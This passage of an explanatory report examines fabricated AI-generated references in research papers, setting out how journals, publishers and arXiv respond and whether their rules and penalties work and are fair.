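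李 and 梅 report that Bauchner regards fabricating references as misconduct that deserves serious consequences. Renee Hoch of PLOS leaves that judgement to institutions because misconduct requires intent. Her answer for both test papers is that the reference list alone cannot settle whether there was misconduct. Eighteen false references make an innocent explanation harder to believe, but a chatbot can produce all 18 in one answer.

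The disagreement is partly about carelessness. US federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless acts as well as deliberate ones, and another commenter on Retraction Watch's article argues that failing to confirm that one's sources exist borders on recklessness. That seems right for an author who knows that chatbots invent references and submits a chatbot's list without checking it, but wrong for one who checked the list and then used a translation tool that altered it.

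Some authors do not know that a co-author used AI on the references. An editor of *Environment and Planning E*, a geography journal, found that the submitted manuscript had correct references, and that a co-author later used ChatGPT to insert the citations and reference list without telling the colleague who had submitted it. The editor concluded that all the sources were real but many details in the references were wrong, and recommended that the publisher take corrective action.

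Institutions have responded differently in the few public cases. After the paper on fertility in Hong Kong turned out to cite works that an AI tool had invented, its senior author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, resigned as associate dean and asked for the retraction. The university said it would deal with the first author, a doctoral student, under its disciplinary procedures.

In 2026, Sweden's national board for research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI. An anonymous complaint had alleged that her book contained hallucinated references. She denied that any were fabricated and called the problems ordinary editing mistakes.

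A journal can retract a paper without waiting for such a ruling if readers can no longer rely on it, whatever the author intended. One journal has retracted an article defending private-equity investment in autism services, according to a Retraction Watch report carried by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Nearly two thirds of the article's references appear not to exist.

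## What journals and preprint servers now require

Most of the rules that editors introduced or tightened in 2026 apply while authors are writing or a journal is still deciding whether to publish, whereas a retraction comes after readers have seen the false reference. Few of these rules mention fabricated references, and even fewer require anyone to look up the references.

### The recommendations that medical journals share

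The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet*, publishes recommendations on how to write, edit and publish medical papers. In January 2026, it added a section on AI and revised its guidance on misconduct (ICMJE, 2026).

ICMJE's new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, opens by holding people responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped them produce and for "citing appropriate sources". The committee also wants every journal to have an AI policy. *Use of AI by Authors* comes closest to a rule on references, requiring authors to ensure "appropriate attribution of all quoted material, including full citations". Taken literally, this covers the sources of quotations but not the ordinary references behind most claims in a medical paper. Authors should also review AI output carefully and disclose their use of AI in both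 the cover letter and the paper.

The ICMJE asks editors to question authors about AI use, and its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns that some authors may not disclose it even when asked. Neither its guidance for authors nor its guidance for editors asks journals to check that cited works exist.

ICMJE's revised text, *Scientific Misconduct*, gives data fabrication, falsification and plagiarism as examples of misconduct. It does not name fabricated references, though the list is open-ended and an editor could treat an invented study in a review as fabricated data. The committee is more explicit about disclosure, stating that failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". An author who forgets to mention ChatGPT therefore breaks a rule with a stated consequence, even after checking every source, while citing an invented study after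 disclosing ChatGPT use breaks only the general duty to be accurate.

Journal Metrics, a website with advice for authors, points out that ICMJE cannot compel journals to follow its recommendations. They take effect when a journal adopts them, as most reputable medical journals do, and enforcement then depends on that journal's editors.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) released new retraction guidelines in September 2025. Under these guidelines, journals should retract a paper if they cannot verify its authorship, if it is unclear who is accountable for it, or if they find misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI (summarised in Library Learning Space, 2025).

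No journal could apply that last ground literally. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of research papers from 2025 contain some AI-assisted text. If that is right and hardly any disclose it, PMC alone would have several hundred thousand papers from that year to consider for retraction. Many journals do not require authors to disclose minor uses such as grammar checks, which would reduce the number, but there would still be more than editors could handle.

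COPE appears to have no guidance specific to fabricated references, though its 2025 update covers citation manipulation, such as adding references to raise someone's citation count. In an article for the publishers' association ALPSP, IOP Publishing says that it rarely sees direct evidence of intent in such cases and that journals have handled them inconsistently. Editors have the same difficulty with fabricated references, because they can usually establish that a source does not exist but not why the authors cited it.

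### Rules that name references

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and 12 other medical journals, updated its AI guidance in August 2026. According to *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), from NISO, a US standards body for publishing and libraries, authors remain responsible, as they were before the update, for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether or not AI helped produce it.

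*Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), from the rheumatology news site RheumNow, reports that authors must not use AI to generate or format references, and that JAMA recommends ordinary reference managers instead. Authors may still use AI to search the literature or translate text if they disclose it and check the results.

The ban on formatting references with AI is the more useful half of JAMA's rule, because authors may not realise that formatting is risky. Copilot had been asked only to format the references in the retracted *PNAS* commentary. A warning not to ask chatbots for sources would not have helped in that case, but JAMA's rule covers it.

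Authors may not use AI to draft opinion pieces or letters to the editor either. RheumNow reports that editors had noticed a surge in these, often from authors without expertise in the topic.

*JAMA* cannot easily tell whether an author has followed the rule on references. A correct reference looks the same whether a chatbot or a reference manager formatted it, so only mistakes can reveal that an author broke the rule. *JAMA's AI Policy*, published by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, is based on the journal's instructions as updated on 8 September. It says *JAMA* may reject a paper, or take corrective action after publication, if the authors did not fully disclose their use of AI. The other journals have their own instructions, whose wording may differ.

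*The Lancet*'s journals hold authors responsible for the accuracy of their references. Sabine Kleinert told 林 in July 2026 that the journals reject a manuscript with inappropriate hallucinated references, even one they had initially accepted. If the problem is widespread, they may also contact the authors' institution and suggest better training in the use of AI. The word "inappropriate" leaves editors some discretion, and Kleinert did not say how many false references would lead to rejection.

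The Royal Society also warns in *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* that AI tools can produce "references which do not exist", and it makes authors responsible for the correctness of all their material.

### What publishers do with a faulty manuscript

The large publishers have mostly explained their practice through spokespeople. The table shows what they told Naddaf and Quill, and Retraction Watch, in spring 2026 about fabricated references found before publication.

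| Publisher | Stated practice |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the authors, and usually rejects it if the faulty references are more than a small proportion or seriously affect the manuscript's integrity |
| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the authors to clarify minor issues |
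| Elsevier | Checks references during screening and editing, with no penalty stated |
| PLOS | Exploring options for screening references across all its journals |

The same manuscript with one false reference could therefore be rejected by Springer Nature, returned for revision by Sage, or queried by Wiley. Practice can also differ within one publisher. Alison Johnston's political economy journal belongs to Taylor & Francis, but she does not let authors resubmit a manuscript she has rejected for fabricated references.

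Springer Nature is stricter with submissions than with published papers, which it corrects if the authors can document an innocent mistake. This makes sense because rejecting a submission delays the authors by some weeks, while a retraction stays on their record and removes a paper that other researchers may already be using.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has the harshest published penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced it in May 2026, according to 404 Media. Authors lose access for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and chatbot comments left in the text. He says such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

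A section chair has to confirm the evidence for an arXiv ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can apply for reinstatement after the one-year ban. In some cases arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. Sigurðsson described the ban as a way to enforce existing standards.

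arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. It makes an exception for people whose names somebody added without their consent, and for collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to find and discipline the person at fault.

A false reference does not always prove that a language model was involved, because the author may have copied it from an older paper. That author also failed to check the source, but arXiv's ban is for unchecked AI output. arXiv would need to consider this before treating a single false reference as incontrovertible evidence.

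Enforcement is the other difficulty. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson said that detection tools take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date.

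bioRxiv and medRxiv, where most medical preprints appear, do not seem to have announced an equivalent ban. It would probably deter fewer people there. Physicists rely on arXiv to circulate their work, whereas a medical researcher who lost access to medRxiv could still send the manuscript straight to a journal.

### Which rules would stop a single invented reference

The table sorts the rules by what they do and considers their effect on an otherwise normal paper with one fabricated reference.

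| What the rule does | Who has one | Effect on one invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Requires authors to disclose AI use | ICMJE, most journals | None, because the authors can disclose AI use and leave the reference in |
| Makes authors responsible for accuracy | Nearly all journals | Very little, because authors were already responsible |
| Forbids AI for generating or formatting references | JAMA | Prevents most cases if authors obey |
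| Checks references before peer review | *The Lancet*, IOP Publishing, Frontiers | Likely to catch it if a person follows up the flag |
| Penalises authors | arXiv, *The Lancet*, Springer Nature | None unless somebody finds the reference, though it may deter others |
| Marks the published record | Journals that follow COPE | None before publication, but warns later readers |

Of the rules in the table, only the ban on AI references and the check before review deal directly with the references. The ban depends on authors knowing about and obeying it. The check is the most valuable rule because it works on both careless and dishonest authors, but it needs a good tool and someone to look up the references it flags.

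Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers run automated checks at submission, before peer review. They also want indexing services to attach integrity warnings to records, so that the warning stays with a reference when other researchers copy it.

As with retractions, deterrence depends on enforcement. If arXiv caught one offender in 20, the average penalty for submitting an unchecked reference would be about 18 days of suspension. A journal that looked up every reference and returned every manuscript with a faulty one would impose a much milder penalty, but nearly every time. That would probably give authors a stronger reason to check.

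### Whether the rules change what authors do

The largest study of journal AI policies covers AI-assisted writing in general and does not measure fabricated references. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in *PNAS* in February 2026, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. He and Bu collected each journal's rules in January 2025 and used a language model to sort them. They found that 3,556 journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy they could identify.

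They then estimated how much of the papers' abstracts came from AI, using a statistical method that works on groups of papers but not on individual ones. The share rose steeply from 2023, equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Three other detection methods gave similar results.

He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements disclosing AI use and found 76. The disclosure rate was still only 0.43% in early 2025, about one fortieth of their estimate of AI use.

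This is good evidence that asking for disclosure does not produce much of it. It is weaker evidence that policies have no effect on AI use, for several reasons:

- He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout.
- By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy. About half of the comparison group therefore adopted a rule within months, some perhaps before the data ended.
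- The method cannot separate language polishing, which most policies allow, from ghostwriting.
- Most policies did not try to reduce AI use in the first place. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed AI for writing and editing.

Some journals also listed help with references and citations as a permitted use of AI. Authors who followed those policies may have asked chatbots for the kind of help that produces fabricated references.

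Disclosure of AI use has risen since 2023, which He and Bu take as a sign that policies may be encouraging more authors to declare it. Their data give this little support. Two thirds of the papers with a disclosure came from journals with a policy, but about 70% of the journals in the sample had one. Unless journals with a policy publish far fewer papers each than the others, their authors disclosed no more often.

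Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, praised the study's use of several methods but objected to its sympathetic account of authors who don't disclose AI use. Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, quotes him as calling failure to disclose "a lie". Glynn also blames vague rules, such as exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

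Asking authors about AI use at submission seems to get more disclosure than a general rule does. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that JAMA Network journals have required authors to answer such questions since 2023. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters, on submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use. That is roughly ten times the rate He and Bu found in published papers, though the journals and dates differ. It is still far below estimates of actual use.

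No journal appears to have published the share of its papers with fabricated references before and after it introduced mandatory checks. The closest case is the AI conference ICLR 2026, where GPTZero's tool flagged references in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every manuscript with a hallucinated reference but would not say how many they rejected.

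Most single journals publish too few papers to measure whether a new check reduces fabricated references. If 1.5% of a journal's papers contained a fabricated reference and the check halved that share, the journal would need about 3,000 papers from before the change and 3,000 from after it to detect the drop reliably. A large publisher could easily assemble that many.

The existing audits cannot show whether the 2026 rules work. The Lancet audit ended in February, a month after ICMJE's update and before the changes at arXiv and JAMA. Papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so those written under JAMA's August rule will mostly appear between late November 2026 and the end of February 2027.

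### Whether strict penalties are fair

Careful people can submit a fabricated reference, as Topaz did, and a translation tool can alter a correct reference list. A rule that rejects every manuscript with a false reference would have rejected Topaz's commentary.

Authors who write in a second language have the most to lose from a strict rule with poor checking. ICMJE recognises that AI can be especially helpful to them, and He and Bu found that AI use grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries. These authors are probably also more likely to cite regional journals that databases miss. Such a rule could therefore harm them both through the tools they use and through false alarms about real sources.

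JAMA's rule addresses most of the objection about translation. Authors may use AI to translate the text if they disclose it, but must keep it away from the references. They can translate the manuscript without its bibliography and add that from a reference manager afterwards. Looking up a title in PubMed takes far less English than writing a paper. But these precautions help only authors who know that chatbots alter references, so journals should explain this in their instructions.

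The ban on AI references is also broader than the problem. The academic search tools that Tay tested invented no references, yet an author who pasted in a list from one of them could break JAMA's rule. A simple ban is easier to understand than a list of approved products, though, and authors can still use the search tools to find papers and export the records from PubMed, which takes a few extra minutes.

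The main argument for strictness, from Mohammad Hosseini, is that somebody else has to deal with every false reference that gets into print. This justifies stopping a manuscript until its authors have fixed the list. It does not require a permanent bar on the manuscript, as in Johnston's journal, or a year's suspension for an author with one false reference and a good explanation. An editor who rejects a paper should also name the reference at fault. Otherwise the authors may send the same list to another journal, and an author whose source is real has no chance to prove it.

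Penalties for whole teams are the hardest to defend. The author who submitted the geography paper did not know that a colleague had used ChatGPT on its references. Under arXiv's usual approach, the submitting author would still share the blame for any false references. Joint responsibility gives every author a reason to read the final list, and the submitting author could have done so. But a warning for a first offence would give them much the same reason and would treat somebody who had acted in good faith less harshly.

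Small journals worry about the work of checking references, and the amount depends almost entirely on the checking tool. A journal with 100 submissions a year and 50 references in each has 5,000 references to check. If the tool wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine references and each false alarm takes ten minutes to look up, an editor spends about four hours a year on them. At 4%, the editor spends 33 hours. The free tool CheckIfExist wrongly flagged 48% in Badalova and Mayr's test, which would mean 400 hours. Ordinary bibliographies are probably easier to check than the references in that test, but a journal that cannot afford a better tool could still end up with the most checking to do.
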